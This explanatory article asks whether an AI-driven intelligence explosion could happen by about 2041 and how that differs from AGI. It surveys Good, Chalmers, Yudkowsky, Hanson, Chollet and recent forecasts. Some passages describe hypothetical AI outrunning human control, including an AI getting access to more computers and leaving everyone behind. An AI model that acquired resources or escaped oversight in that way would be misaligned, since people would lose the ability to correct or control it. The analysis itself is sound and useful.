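# Will an intelligence explosion happen within about fifteen years, and how does it differ from AGI?

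## What is an intelligence explosion?

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical event in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, and AI progress speeds up sharply as a result. The idea is about sixty years old, and for most of that time it was pure speculation because no machine could do research. Today AI systems write most of the code at the companies that build them, and those companies aim to automate much of the remaining work. Researchers disagree about whether a sharp speed-up will follow and about what "intelligence explosion" means. The same events can meet one definition and fall well short of another.

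### Good's argument

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. He argued that because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind. Good concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

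That is nearly all of Good's argument, and most of the paper deals with how a brain or a machine might represent meaning and recall information. Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain vast artificial neural circuitry, which is a fair description of the leading AI systems of 2026. He also thought it more probable than not that such a machine would exist before the end of the twentieth century, but none did.

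Good's argument only implies that the process repeats, as Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. A first AI builds a second, the second builds a third, and so on. Good also didn't specify how long each round takes or how much better each machine is than the last. If every round took a decade, machines would still end up far ahead of human intelligence, but few people would call it an explosion. Economists now question Good's claim that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) note that it need not follow if new ideas get harder to find, or if a lack of some other input stalls the process.

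### How AI gets better

A modern AI system, or model, is a very large set of numbers inside a computer program. Developers train it by running the program on an enormous amount of text or other data while an automatic procedure repeatedly adjusts the numbers to improve the output. Better models come from more chips, better algorithms, more and better data, and the people who put these together.

Chips supply computing power, or compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had the equivalent of about 103,000 Nvidia H100s (a standard AI chip) at the end of 2023 and about 1.7 million at the end of 2025, roughly a 17-fold increase.

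Algorithms are the methods for turning compute and data into a capable model. A common measure of them is algorithmic efficiency, or how little compute it takes to reach a given level of ability. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate it with GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019. Between 2019 and 2026, the compute needed to train a model to GPT-2's level fell by a factor of 700, or about 2.5 per year. However, GPT-2 is tiny by present standards, and savings at one scale do not carry over directly to another.

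Training data used to be mostly internet text and worked examples from human experts. In mathematics and coding, where a computer can check an answer, models now also learn from which of their own attempts succeed.

*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on an expert workshop, divides the human work in AI research between research scientists and research engineers. Scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments, try to explain odd results and decide which ideas get scarce compute. Engineers write the code for an experiment, monitor it for crashes, fix bugs and build datasets. AI systems have so far been most useful for the engineering.

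Compute itself has three uses, and much of the argument about an intelligence explosion turns on keeping them apart:

- **Training compute** goes into building a model.
- **Experimental compute** goes into testing research ideas, often on smaller models, before a company commits to a big training run.
- **Inference compute** goes into running a finished model, for instance when somebody asks a chatbot a question.

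The final training runs that produce released models take up only a minority of AI companies' research budgets. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, with only about a tenth going to final runs for released models. The rest paid for experiments, generating artificial data and other research. At two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, final runs took about 23% and 12%. These figures measure dollars rather than calculations, and experiments tend to use chips less efficiently, but by either measure AI research involves a lot of trial and error on expensive machines. Inference is also a large expense. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and inference in 2025.

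### The loop, in software and in hardware

Together, these pieces turn Good's argument into a process that a company could run. It starts when a model can do some of the research, such as coding and launching an experiment. The company runs many copies of the model at once on its inference compute, so more research gets done. Some of that research succeeds, perhaps producing a training method that reaches the same ability with half the compute. The company uses the method to build its next model, which is more capable or needs less compute to run, or both. The new model then takes over more of the research, and the same chips can run more copies or more capable ones.

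*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) roughly estimates that OpenAI alone could run the equivalent of 20 million human researchers. OpenAI has enough inference compute to generate about ten trillion tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) a day. On one set of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, or one working day for a human researcher. Dividing the first number by the second gives 20 million, and allowing for a factor of ten either way gives a range of 2 million to 200 million, compared with the thousands that leading AI companies employ now. The estimate assumes that an AI as good as an expert researcher would need no more compute to run than today's models, which nobody can yet check. It also counts only workers, who would still have to share the chips on which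 they test their ideas.

Older technologies have feedback loops too. Better computer chips run better software for designing chips, and this has gone on for decades without an explosion. According to Chan and colleagues, AI would differ in how much of the work it does. A design tool speeds up one part of an engineer's job and leaves the rest to the engineer. As AI systems take over more of AI research, each improvement speeds up a larger share of the process that produces the next one.

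The loop can run through software or hardware. On the software route, AI systems improve algorithms, data and code while the stock of chips stays roughly fixed. Ord lists several forms this could take. An AI could make the next model cheaper to train or more capable. It could also fine-tune its own parameters, or rewrite its harness, the surrounding program that gives a model its tools and instructions. On the hardware route, AI systems design better chips that existing factories can make, or develop new tools and processes for making faster chips.

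Recent work concentrates on software mainly because of speed. A company can use an improved model for research almost as soon as it exists. A better chip design still has to be manufactured, and new factories and data centres take years to build, whereas software improvements don't have to wait for construction. They can still take time, since the largest training runs can last three months or more, and Ord expects many turns of the loop to take months or even years. But a new harness needs no training run.

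Researchers call a speed-up that comes from software alone a software intelligence explosion. Holding the number of chips fixed isolates the effect of software, though nobody expects companies to stop buying chips. Cunningham and colleagues describe another loop, in which more capable AI earns more revenue, the revenue buys more chips, and the chips make AI more capable. This loop is already running. It could add to a software explosion, or keep progress going if software alone were too weak, but it can move only as fast as new facilities can be built.

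### What counts as an explosion

Chan and colleagues define an intelligence explosion as a dramatic acceleration of AI progress, driven by AI, in which advances that would otherwise take years happen in months or less. They contrast this with the last few years, when progress was rapid but fairly steady. Toner and colleagues describe a similar idea, "compounding acceleration", in which AI-made improvements build on one another.

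Cunningham and colleagues use the term much more strictly, for the case in which AI capabilities go to infinity in finite time. This sounds mystical, but it describes the shape of a curve. Ord retells an example that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. Suppose that AI systems take over the work of making computers faster, and that the first doubling of speed takes two years. The AI researchers run on those computers, so they now work twice as fast, and the next doubling takes one year. The one after that takes six months, then three. Add up all the doublings, however many there are, and the total never passes four years:

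2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4

So in the model, computer speed exceeds every finite level before the fourth year ends. Real computers could not do this, because some problems must be solved step by step and hardware speed has physical limits. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a literal infinity, and treats such curves as descriptions that may fit well for a while and then fail.

Cunningham and colleagues focus on self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress keeps speeding up without any growth in human labour or computing power. Their analysis doesn't depend on progress becoming infinite either. Chan and colleagues consider self-sustaining acceleration necessary for a software explosion as they define it. It is hardly sufficient, since progress that sped up by 1% a year would also count as self-sustaining acceleration.

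A hypothetical case shows how much the definitions differ. Suppose that in 2033 a company hands all its AI research over to AI systems, and within eighteen months its progress is ten times as fast as today's. Chan and colleagues calculate roughly this path for full automation, assuming that research stays as productive as it has been and nothing else slows progress. The company keeps up that pace for one year, making ten years' worth of progress at today's rate, and then slows down as the easy gains run out.

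This is plainly an intelligence explosion by the standard of Chan and colleagues, but not by that of Cunningham and colleagues, because capabilities remained finite throughout. In Good's account, an ultraintelligent machine sets off the explosion, so the answer depends on the AI that started the process. A system that was better than everyone at AI research but worse than a good lawyer at handling a dispute would not be ultraintelligent. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) suggest testing whether human-level AI leads fairly rapidly to systems far more capable than humanity as a whole. Ten years' worth of progress might or might not be enough to produce such systems.

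Human intelligence could also fall far behind, as Good said it would, without years of progress happening in months. This would be the case if each successor to an ultraintelligent machine needed a new kind of chip factory and took six years to arrive.

From here on, an "intelligence explosion" is an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less, as Chan and colleagues define it. Under the strict mathematical definition, an explosion would never happen, so asking when would be pointless. Good's definition requires a machine that is better than people at everything, and a speed-up may not need one. Chan and colleagues' definition is imprecise. It covers both three years of progress in nine months, a fourfold speed-up, and ten years in one month, a 120-fold speed-up. They acknowledge that a precise test is still lacking. "Within about fifteen years" means by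 the end of 2041.

The definition also separates an explosion from recursive self-improvement, though people often use the terms interchangeably. Ord applies the latter term to any case of AI helping to build better AI, even if humans do almost all the work or the gains soon fizzle out. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reserves it in *When AI builds itself* for an AI that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously, and adds that "we are not there yet".

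Recursive self-improvement in Ord's sense is already routine. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that AI wrote over 80% of its approved code in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. Toner and colleagues describe a workshop participant from a leading AI company who was using internal AI tools to generate around a thousand practice environments for training future models, far more than he could have built alone.

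So the dispute is about acceleration. Some experts at that workshop expected rapid progress towards highly automated research and very advanced AI, while others expected slower progress that levels off much earlier. Outside observers are similarly divided. Some see the early stages of Good's loop, while others see another useful tool, like the programming languages that replaced machine code. Toner and colleagues warn that new data on how companies use AI may not settle the matter, because the two camps assume different things about how AI research works.

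## How does an intelligence explosion differ from AGI?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. It is a level of ability, so a tester could in principle check for it by comparing one system with a group of people on a single day. An intelligence explosion is a change in the rate of progress, regardless of how good the AI was at the start. To detect one, the tester would have to compare how much AI improved over the past few months with how much it used to improve in a year.

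AI that matches people at most tasks might still lack the skills needed for AI research, and AI might excel at that research while being poor at many other tasks. People tend to conflate AGI with an intelligence explosion because Good's argument starts from a machine that surpasses people at everything, including AI research.

### Definitions of AGI

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This standard is high and hard to check, because whether a system outperforms people at a job depends partly on whether anyone lets it do the job. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan give an example in AI as Normal Technology's *AGI is not a milestone* (2025). If society refuses to let AI systems run large medical experiments on people, no AI can do a medical researcher's whole job, however capable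 it is.

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) at Google DeepMind, in *Position*, proposed "Levels of AGI" instead of a single threshold. They compare a system with people who have the relevant skill, across most non-physical tasks, including learning new ones. "Emerging AGI" is about as good as an unskilled person or slightly better. "Competent AGI" is at least as good as the median skilled adult, "Expert AGI" reaches the 90th percentile of skilled adults, and "Exceptional AGI" reaches the 99th. Superintelligence outperforms everyone. The ratings depend on what a system could do, whether or not anyone uses it.

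Other people's definitions of AGI correspond to different levels on this scale. Morris and colleagues place OpenAI's at Exceptional and most others at Competent. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that existing chatbots were already AGI because they could attempt almost anything, which corresponds to Emerging. People using these three definitions could therefore date the arrival of AGI to three different years, even if they were observing the same technology.

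In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) compare AI with a well-educated adult, using tests designed by psychologists for people. They score ten abilities, such as reasoning, memory and vision, at up to 10% each, and a total of 100% is AGI. OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. Both models are now old, but GPT-5's scores still show how uneven a model's abilities can be. It got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing long-term memories, because it could not keep learning from experience.

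Suppose a later model does most office work better than people, and makes up for its bad memory by keeping and searching enormous files of notes. It might well meet OpenAI's definition, yet it could never score above 90% on the test by Hendrycks and colleagues. A model could also score 100% on that test without meeting OpenAI's definition, because Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately leave out specialised professional knowledge, and the model could still be worse than a tax lawyer at tax law.

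The definition of AGI can shift forecasts by decades. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) cites a 2023 survey of AI academics whose median date for AGI was 2047 under one definition and 2116 under another.

### Four ways it could go

In Good's scenario, AGI comes before the intelligence explosion. Suppose that in 2034 a company finishes a model that does nearly every desk job as well as a skilled person, including AI research. The company sets millions of copies to work on the next model, which is finished in four months instead of a year. The one after that takes six weeks. By the end of 2035, AI has advanced as far as it otherwise would have by 2045.

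The same model could also arrive without causing an intelligence explosion. Its copies might be capable but have to wait for chips to test their ideas, and human researchers might already have found most of the easy improvements. The company's customers would then get an excellent digital workforce, but AI would keep improving at roughly the same pace as before.

In Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, the policy writer Dean Ball illustrates how much automating AI research might increase efficiency gains. He imagines a company with 1,000 research staff, of whom 800 look for efficiency gains within current methods and 200 explore new ones. He cites an estimate by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that human-led research makes a company's use of compute about four times as efficient each year. If ten times the researchers found ten times the gains, efficiency would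 rise 40-fold each year. Ball thinks this unlikely, and suggests that automation might only double the yearly gain to eightfold, or raise it by a fifth to 4.8-fold.

Because efficiency gains multiply from year to year, these figures imply less acceleration than they seem to. At the old rate of fourfold a year, a 40-fold gain would take about 2.7 years, an eightfold gain 18 months and a 4.8-fold gain less than 14 months. Even Ball's extreme case therefore amounts to under three years of progress in one year, which is borderline as an explosion. But the calculation leaves out the 200 people working on new methods, and a big discovery there could change this conclusion.

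An explosion could also start before AGI. Suppose that in 2031 a company has an AI system that writes code and chooses experiments better than the company's best engineers do. The system can't follow a film and would manage a hospital badly, but neither weakness slows its research. Progress speeds up tenfold, and the system's successors gain the missing abilities. Something like this happens in *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025. Its co-author Scott Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that the scenario's coding agents set off an explosion that "plows through the human level" and continues to superintelligence.

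Chan and colleagues give several reasons why companies might automate AI research before most other work. Nearly all AI research happens on computers, and much of it has clear measures of success. Automating it would also give a company a large advantage over its rivals. Finally, AI companies know their own work better than they know other kinds of work, and they have the data on it.

How far such a system could fall short of AGI depends on what AI research requires. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish AGI from "Recursive AI", which can do all AI research without human input and could come before or after AGI. On their scale, a system that couldn't process sound would lose ten points but might still be a superb researcher. Poor long-term memory would be a bigger handicap. They argue that loading everything into a model's working memory fails for tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated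 context, and many research projects are like that. Ball adds that deciding who gets compute involves persuasion and office politics, which look much harder to automate than coding. The more AI research depends on such abilities, the more a system that can do all of it would resemble AGI.

Finally, neither AGI nor an intelligence explosion may have arrived by 2041. In this case, AI systems write nearly all software and draft most documents, but people still decide what to build and check the results. The systems still struggle with work that they have to learn on the job, and progress is no faster than it was in the 2020s. *RSI Is the New AGI* (2026), by the editors of the AI newsletter The Batch, takes a similar view, describing AGI and recursive self-improvement as distant and probably several breakthroughs away. It stresses the gap between agents that carry out engineers' requests and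 agents that manage the whole project. But it also reports that part of this gap has been closing quickly. By Anthropic's own measure, its coding agent solved under 20% of open-ended problems in September 2025 and 76% in May 2026.

### Narrow and broad capabilities

An explosion that starts before AGI might also stay narrow. Cunningham and colleagues divide AI's capabilities into narrow ones, which help to improve algorithms, and broad ones, which raise economic output. The self-improvement loop needs only the narrow ones, so it can continue even if AI gets no better at other work, such as selling insurance.

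Their mathematics makes the same point with elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1%. In their model, progress in algorithms accelerates by itself if

a + (b × c) > 1

Here *a* is the effect of existing algorithmic efficiency on the flow of new improvements, *b* is the effect of narrow capabilities on that flow, and *c* is the effect of efficiency on narrow capabilities. Broad capabilities appear nowhere in the condition. For them to accelerate too, the sum needs another term:

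a + (b × c) + s > 1

The term *s* measures whether better algorithms are becoming more or less useful for everything else. If each 1% gain in efficiency weakens the link between efficiency and broad capabilities by 0.3%, then *s* is −0.3. Suppose *a* + (*b* × *c*) is 1.2. Algorithms then improve faster and faster, but the second sum is only 0.9, so the growth of economically useful abilities slows.

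The link might weaken because AI could surpass people at improving algorithms while progress in other practical fields stalls for lack of data. Cunningham and colleagues point out that computers already beat people at many well-defined optimisation problems, so existing methods with more compute might be enough to surpass people at improving algorithms. AI might then solve long-standing mathematical puzzles within weeks but make slow progress at messier work. They consider a narrow acceleration more likely than a broad one in the near term.

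They also call the clean division a strong simplification, because narrow progress can lead to broader progress. A system trying only to raise benchmark scores might discover how to make models learn efficiently on the job, which would help with almost everything. Their best guess is that the link between algorithmic efficiency and AI capabilities, as benchmarks measure them, has not been weakening. They have no such estimate for the abilities that matter to the wider economy.

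The definition of an intelligence explosion is also unclear about narrow accelerations, because it refers to "AI progress" without specifying what kind. Ten years of gains in algorithmic efficiency within one year would look like an explosion to the engineers who measured them, but an employer whose AI tools had improved only slightly that year might not notice anything unusual.

### A ladder of milestones

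One response is to track several milestones instead of a single threshold. AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* starts with a superhuman coder, which does the best human coder's job on AI research tasks, but faster and cheaply enough for a company to run many copies. The next milestone is a superhuman AI researcher, which does the best human AI researcher's job, again faster and cheaply enough to run many copies. A later milestone is superintelligence, which is far better than the best people at nearly all intellectual tasks.

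The forecast estimates that algorithms would improve five times as fast with a superhuman coder as with human researchers alone, and 25 times as fast with a superhuman AI researcher. The forecasters think people working without AI help would most likely need about four years to get from the first milestone to the second, with an 80% range of 1.5 to 10 years. Because research would already be running at five times the human pace at the first milestone and would keep speeding up towards 25 times, their median forecast for the gap is about four months. The speed-ups are the forecasters' own judgements, and a company short of chips for experiments might see much smaller ones.

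In its revised model of December 2025, the AI Futures Project changed the first milestone to an "automated coder", which can replace a company's entire coding staff. It also added a milestone for AI that is at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all intellectual tasks. That standard is stricter than most definitions of AGI, and in the model it is met after AI research is fully automated. AI that meets a weaker definition could come earlier. The forecasters call their conversion from research skill to general ability very rough, so the milestones are a better guide to what happens inside an AI company than to when AI could do all other jobs.

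### Is AGI a milestone at all?

Kapoor and Narayanan contrast AGI with the atomic bomb. The Manhattan Project's success was beyond doubt and affected the world immediately. They expect AGI to have no such clear arrival or immediate effects. They argue that there is no particular threshold at which a system's properties suddenly change, and that a company's announcement of AGI would give businesses and governments no reason to do anything differently the next day.

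Their main reason is that technology spreads slowly. Electricity, computers and the internet each took decades to change the economy, because firms had to develop products, retrain staff and reorganise work around them. Even during the Industrial Revolution, annual growth averaged under 3%. Kapoor and Narayanan expect AI to spread at a similar pace, whatever it can do in a laboratory.

They also doubt that AGI would set off an intelligence explosion. They note that AI already does a good deal of AI research, and that progress is still limited by slow data collection, expensive computing and researchers crowding around fashionable ideas. But they are much less confident about this, and accept that recursive self-improvement could have some sudden effects even if wider adoption stayed slow. They therefore want early warning systems for recursive self-improvement. They add that definitions of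 AGI would not provide such a warning, because either could exist while the other was still far off.

That concession brings them close to people who expect far more from AI. Toner (2026), an AI policy researcher, suggests dropping the term "AGI" and naming the specific development that is supposed to change things. One of her examples is fully automated AI research, because it could lead to an intelligence explosion. Chan and colleagues also focus on this development. The argument from slow adoption applies less to automated AI research, since the company that builds the AI is also the first to use it.

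Automated research would still be a poor match for the atomic bomb, because Ball expects it to arrive gradually and almost entirely out of public view, with no single event that outsiders could recognise. This is partly why Chan and colleagues want governments to consider making companies report how much of their research AI does and how fast their algorithms are improving. They also accept some of the argument for slow effects, writing that even AI that was better than people at everything might not speed up technology much if experiments, supply chains and regulation still took as long as before.

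### Why a date for AGI is not a date for an explosion

A forecast of AGI leaves open whether an intelligence explosion will follow, how long it will take to start, and whether it might come first. These questions need separate estimates based on different evidence. Even after AI has completely taken over AI research, outcomes vary widely in the AI Futures Project's simulations. Superintelligence follows within months in some runs, but in others the explosion dies out and superintelligence isn't reached until more chips are available.

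Eli Lifland, one of the project's forecasters, put his median date for the arrival of advanced AI about a year and a half later than the model's, mainly because the model might contain mistakes and doesn't account for possible data shortages. But he raised the chance of getting from an automated coder to superintelligence in under three years from the model's 43% to 60%, largely because the model leaves out the automation of chip design, chip production and the wider economy.

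To turn a forecast of AGI into a forecast of an explosion by 2041, a forecaster needs three probabilities: that AGI arrives by then, that an explosion happens by then if AGI does arrive, and that one happens anyway if it doesn't. Take two people who both give AGI an 80% chance. One thinks an explosion has a 30% chance with AGI and 5% without it. The other says 70% and 25%. Their overall estimates are:

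(0.8 × 0.3) + (0.2 × 0.05) = 25%

(0.8 × 0.7) + (0.2 × 0.25) = 61%

They agree completely about AGI, yet one thinks an explosion is more than twice as likely as the other does. Timing also matters, because someone certain that AGI will arrive in 2039 and lead to an explosion three years later would have to predict no explosion by the end of 2041.

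## Does it follow that a machine as able as its makers would build superintelligence?

Good's argument started from a machine that already surpassed its makers, but AGI, as most people define it, would only match them. It could presumably build another machine of the same ability, and it isn't obvious why the process should go any further. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers filled in the missing steps and laid the argument out as premises, so that anyone who rejected the conclusion would have to say which premise was wrong.

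### From AI to AI++

Chalmers distinguishes three levels of ability. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average person, and "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent person. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument runs:

1. There will be AI.
2. If there is AI, there will soon be AI+.
3. If there is AI+, there will soon be AI++.
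4. So there will be AI++.

Each line carries the qualification "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their ability to build other intelligent systems. Examples are nuclear war, an energy shortage, a ban, or unwillingness. Chalmers thought reluctance or deliberate prevention was the most likely obstacle. But when he discussed this with cadets and staff at West Point, the consensus was that the US government would not block the research, because doing so would make a foreign power more likely to succeed first.

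Chalmers's timescales are loose. He predicts AI within centuries and takes "soon" to mean within decades, though he thinks "within years" would also be reasonable. If the move from AI+ to AI++ took forty years, all his predictions would hold without an intelligence explosion by 2041.

Chalmers gives two arguments that there will be AI. The brain is a physical machine, so people should eventually be able to simulate one closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. And evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers should be able to do it faster. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom questioned the argument from evolution. They pointed out that even if intelligence evolved on hardly any planets, we would still find ourselves on one where it had. Chalmers agreed in *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012) that this argument should play only a secondary role.

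Getting from AI, which matches people, to AI+, which surpasses them, depends on how the AI was made. Chalmers calls a method "extendible" if people can easily improve it to produce more intelligent systems. Human reproduction creates human-level intelligence but isn't extendible, because getting better at it doesn't produce more intelligent children. Simulating a brain isn't obviously extendible either, because a perfect copy is only as intelligent as the original. Machine learning is extendible, because developers can improve the learning procedure or run it for longer. The leading AI systems of 2026 all come from machine learning, so this step looks more likely to succeed now than it did in 2010. It could still fail if human intelligence were close to an upper limit, but it would be quite a coincidence if evolution had stopped there.

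### Better each time, but by how much?

The argument depends mostly on the step from AI+ to AI++. Chalmers imagines people building the first AI+, which surpasses them by some margin. Because it is more intelligent than they are, it can build a successor that surpasses it by at least the same margin, and so on. If each machine were 10% more intelligent than its maker, the 49th would be over 100 times as intelligent as the people who built the first.

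The chain works only if the margin never shrinks. Chalmers calls the assumption behind this the proportionality thesis: an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Without it, every machine could build a better one and the chain could still get nowhere. Suppose that the first machine beats its makers by 1 point on some scale, the second beats the first by ½, and the third beats the second by ¼. The total gain is then

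1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 2

However many machines there are, their total gain never exceeds 2 points, so if the makers scored 10, no machine would score above 12. In Solomonoff's example, the waiting times shrank in the same kind of series, so computer speed shot up, but here the gains shrink, so progress stalls no matter how quickly the machines arrive.

Other patterns are possible too:

| Gain from each new machine | Total gain after 5 machines | After 10 machines | In the long run |
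|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 4, 8, … | 31 | 1,023 | No limit |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, … | 5 | 10 | No limit |
| 1, ½, ⅓, ¼, … | 2.28 | 2.93 | No limit, but a gain of 10 takes over 12,000 machines |
| 1, ½, ¼, ⅛, … | 1.94 | 1.998 | Never above 2 |

In all four cases, each machine builds a better one, but if every machine takes equally long to build, only the top row looks like an explosion.

The computer scientist Drew McDermott objected that Chalmers's chain might converge in this way. Chalmers replied that his definitions rule this out, because each step must be at least as big as the first. This answers the logical objection but doesn't show whether real machines would keep taking steps of that size.

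Chalmers offers little evidence that they would. He guesses that a 10% increase in ability would lead to breakthroughs worth much more than 10%. He also argues that a relatively small advantage in design ability over an average person let Alan Turing design a computer, while the average person designed nothing important. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad objects that this is a single example from the very beginning of computing, when easy discoveries were still plentiful. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than him but much worse at designing computers.

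A teacher in a Berkeley audience parodied Good's argument. In the parody, a superteacher is someone we teach to be better at teaching than any existing teacher. Teaching teachers is a kind of teaching, so a superteacher could produce even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. But a teacher who is 10% better may not produce pupils who teach 10% better, and human brains can absorb only so much. Good's argument has the same form, so we can't conclude from the form alone that an intelligence explosion is likely. The case for one has to rest on some difference between designing AI and training teachers.

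Chalmers's fallback argument is that even if machines stopped getting cleverer soon after passing people, they could become faster and more numerous. He imagines a being that achieves in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project achieved in five years. Marcus Hutter's *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) distinguishes this kind of speed explosion from an intelligence explosion. However, a huge number of fast, merely excellent researchers might advance AI research just as quickly as more intelligent ones.

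### Returns on reinvestment

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI. His *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) turned the proportionality thesis into a question about investment: if an AI improves and uses its improved abilities for further AI research, how much more does it improve? He calls this the return on cognitive reinvestment. The investment could go into more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms.

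He illustrates the idea with the first human-made nuclear chain reaction, in Chicago in December 1942. Each neutron led to an average of *k* new neutrons. The reaction dies away if *k* is below 1 and grows exponentially if it is above 1. The Chicago pile had a *k* of 1.0006, and its neutron level doubled every two minutes. It grew this slowly because it depended on the small share of neutrons that uranium releases after a delay. With the same *k* from immediate neutrons alone, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. So *k* determines whether the process grows, but its speed also depends on how long each round takes.

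Yudkowsky describes three possibilities for AI:

- **Fizzle (*k* below 1).** Each further gain in ability takes exponentially more computing power. Even millions of copies of a genius like the mathematician John von Neumann achieve little more than one would.
- **Combustion (*k* slightly above 1).** AI takes over a growing share of the world's intellectual work, and economic growth gradually speeds up.
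- **Explosion (*k* well above 1).** An AI improves itself by rewriting its software or getting access to more computers, without having to wait for new chip factories.

The historical evidence Yudkowsky collects is mixed. In chess, exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear increases in programs' ratings. Better software helped much more. IBM's Deep Blue had a rating of about 2,700, while a later program, Deep Rybka 3, reached about 3,200 with a fifth of the computing power. Human evolution doesn't seem to have hit steeply diminishing returns, since it didn't take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as it took to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. But although scientists publish exponentially more papers than they used to, Yudkowsky doubts that the world changed more between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970. He concludes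 that no single law covers all these cases.

Yudkowsky's main reason for expecting high returns from AI is that people have never been able to reinvest in their own brains. Farming, science and computers made humanity far more productive, but people couldn't use those gains to get bigger or faster brains, whereas an AI could. This is a good reason to think that AI would get higher returns than people have, but it doesn't show how much higher, and he acknowledged that nobody understood the subject well enough to calculate it.

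### One machine or a whole economy?

Yudkowsky had debated these questions with the economist Robin Hanson in late 2008, in a series of essays later published as a book, and again in 2011. Yudkowsky thought that a single AI could improve itself so quickly that it left everyone else behind. Hanson expected gains to spread across the economy. In Yudkowsky's summary of Hanson's position, no single AI would contribute more than a tiny fraction of all progress in computer science, just as no single person or company does now.

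"Gradual" is relative here. Hanson predicted that the world economy's doubling time would eventually fall to between a month and a year. At 3% annual growth, it is about 23 years.

Much of the disagreement was about which parts of history to learn from. Hanson compared the arrival of advanced AI to earlier economic speed-ups, such as the invention of farming. Yudkowsky compared it to the origin of human intelligence, or of life itself. He also argued against simply extending past trends, because they came from researchers whose brains never got faster. He imagined engineers who think a million times as fast as people, and so do a year of thinking in 31 seconds. It would be strange if they still needed 18 months to design the next generation of chips. They might have to wait for factories and experiments, but that is a reason to work out what causes the delays, as Yudkowsky recommends, rather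 than to trust the old trend.

*Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production* adds a condition for Yudkowsky's scenario. One project would get far ahead of its rivals only if self-improvement were the fastest way to improve. If a project could improve faster by borrowing other people's ideas, its rivals could keep up by doing the same.

So far, AI development has fallen somewhere between the two pictures. The strongest AI systems come from a few companies with thousands of employees and vast numbers of chips. But an intelligence explosion could happen even if neither side is right about who pulls ahead. If AI research became ten times as fast at twenty companies at once, that would be an explosion even though no single machine had pulled ahead of the others.

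### Does intelligence depend on its surroundings?

François Chollet, who created the AI programming library Keras, thinks the whole debate rests on a misunderstanding of intelligence. In an essay called *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*, he objected to treating intelligence as a "brain in jar" that engineers could improve without changing anything around it. Children who grow up without human culture don't develop human intelligence, and a brilliant person born 10,000 years ago had little chance to use their talents. Today, people with exceptionally high IQs don't take over the world. Chollet expected civilisation as a whole to build superhuman AI over a long period, and thought such an AI could no more outdo civilisation on its own than any of us can.

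In MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), Yudkowsky agrees that any mind needs some experience of its environment, but argues that it doesn't necessarily need a lot. People built up their knowledge of the board game Go over generations, and the program AlphaGo Zero overtook them after three days of playing against itself. He also argues that comparing people with one another tells us little about the limits of machines, because all human brains are similar in size, speed and design. Judging those limits by the cleverest people would be like concluding that humans couldn't reach the Moon because the cleverest chimpanzee couldn't build a rocket.

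Go is an unusually favourable example because the program has all the rules and gets a result at the end of every game, whereas testing a research idea can take an expensive experiment. On the other hand, today's models do learn from human culture, since developers train them on an enormous amount of human writing. Chalmers adds that if a body or a society is essential to intelligence, designers can give an AI those too.

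Chollet's second argument is that self-improvement is common and doesn't usually lead to explosions. Robots make better robots, and empires conquer land that makes them more powerful. Then some other part of the system limits progress, which ends up linear or levels off. Science is his main example. He thinks physics advanced about as much between 1950 and 2000 as it did between 1900 and 1950. In AI Podcast's *François Chollet*, he says the growing number of scientific papers measures the resources science consumes, not the progress it makes.

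*Lossy self-improvement* makes a similar case about current AI. It argues that an explosion would require models to keep producing better models, each new model to bring bigger improvements than the last, and the process not to lose efficiency. The paper predicts that AI will cause huge social changes within a few years, but that the trend will look more linear than exponential in hindsight.

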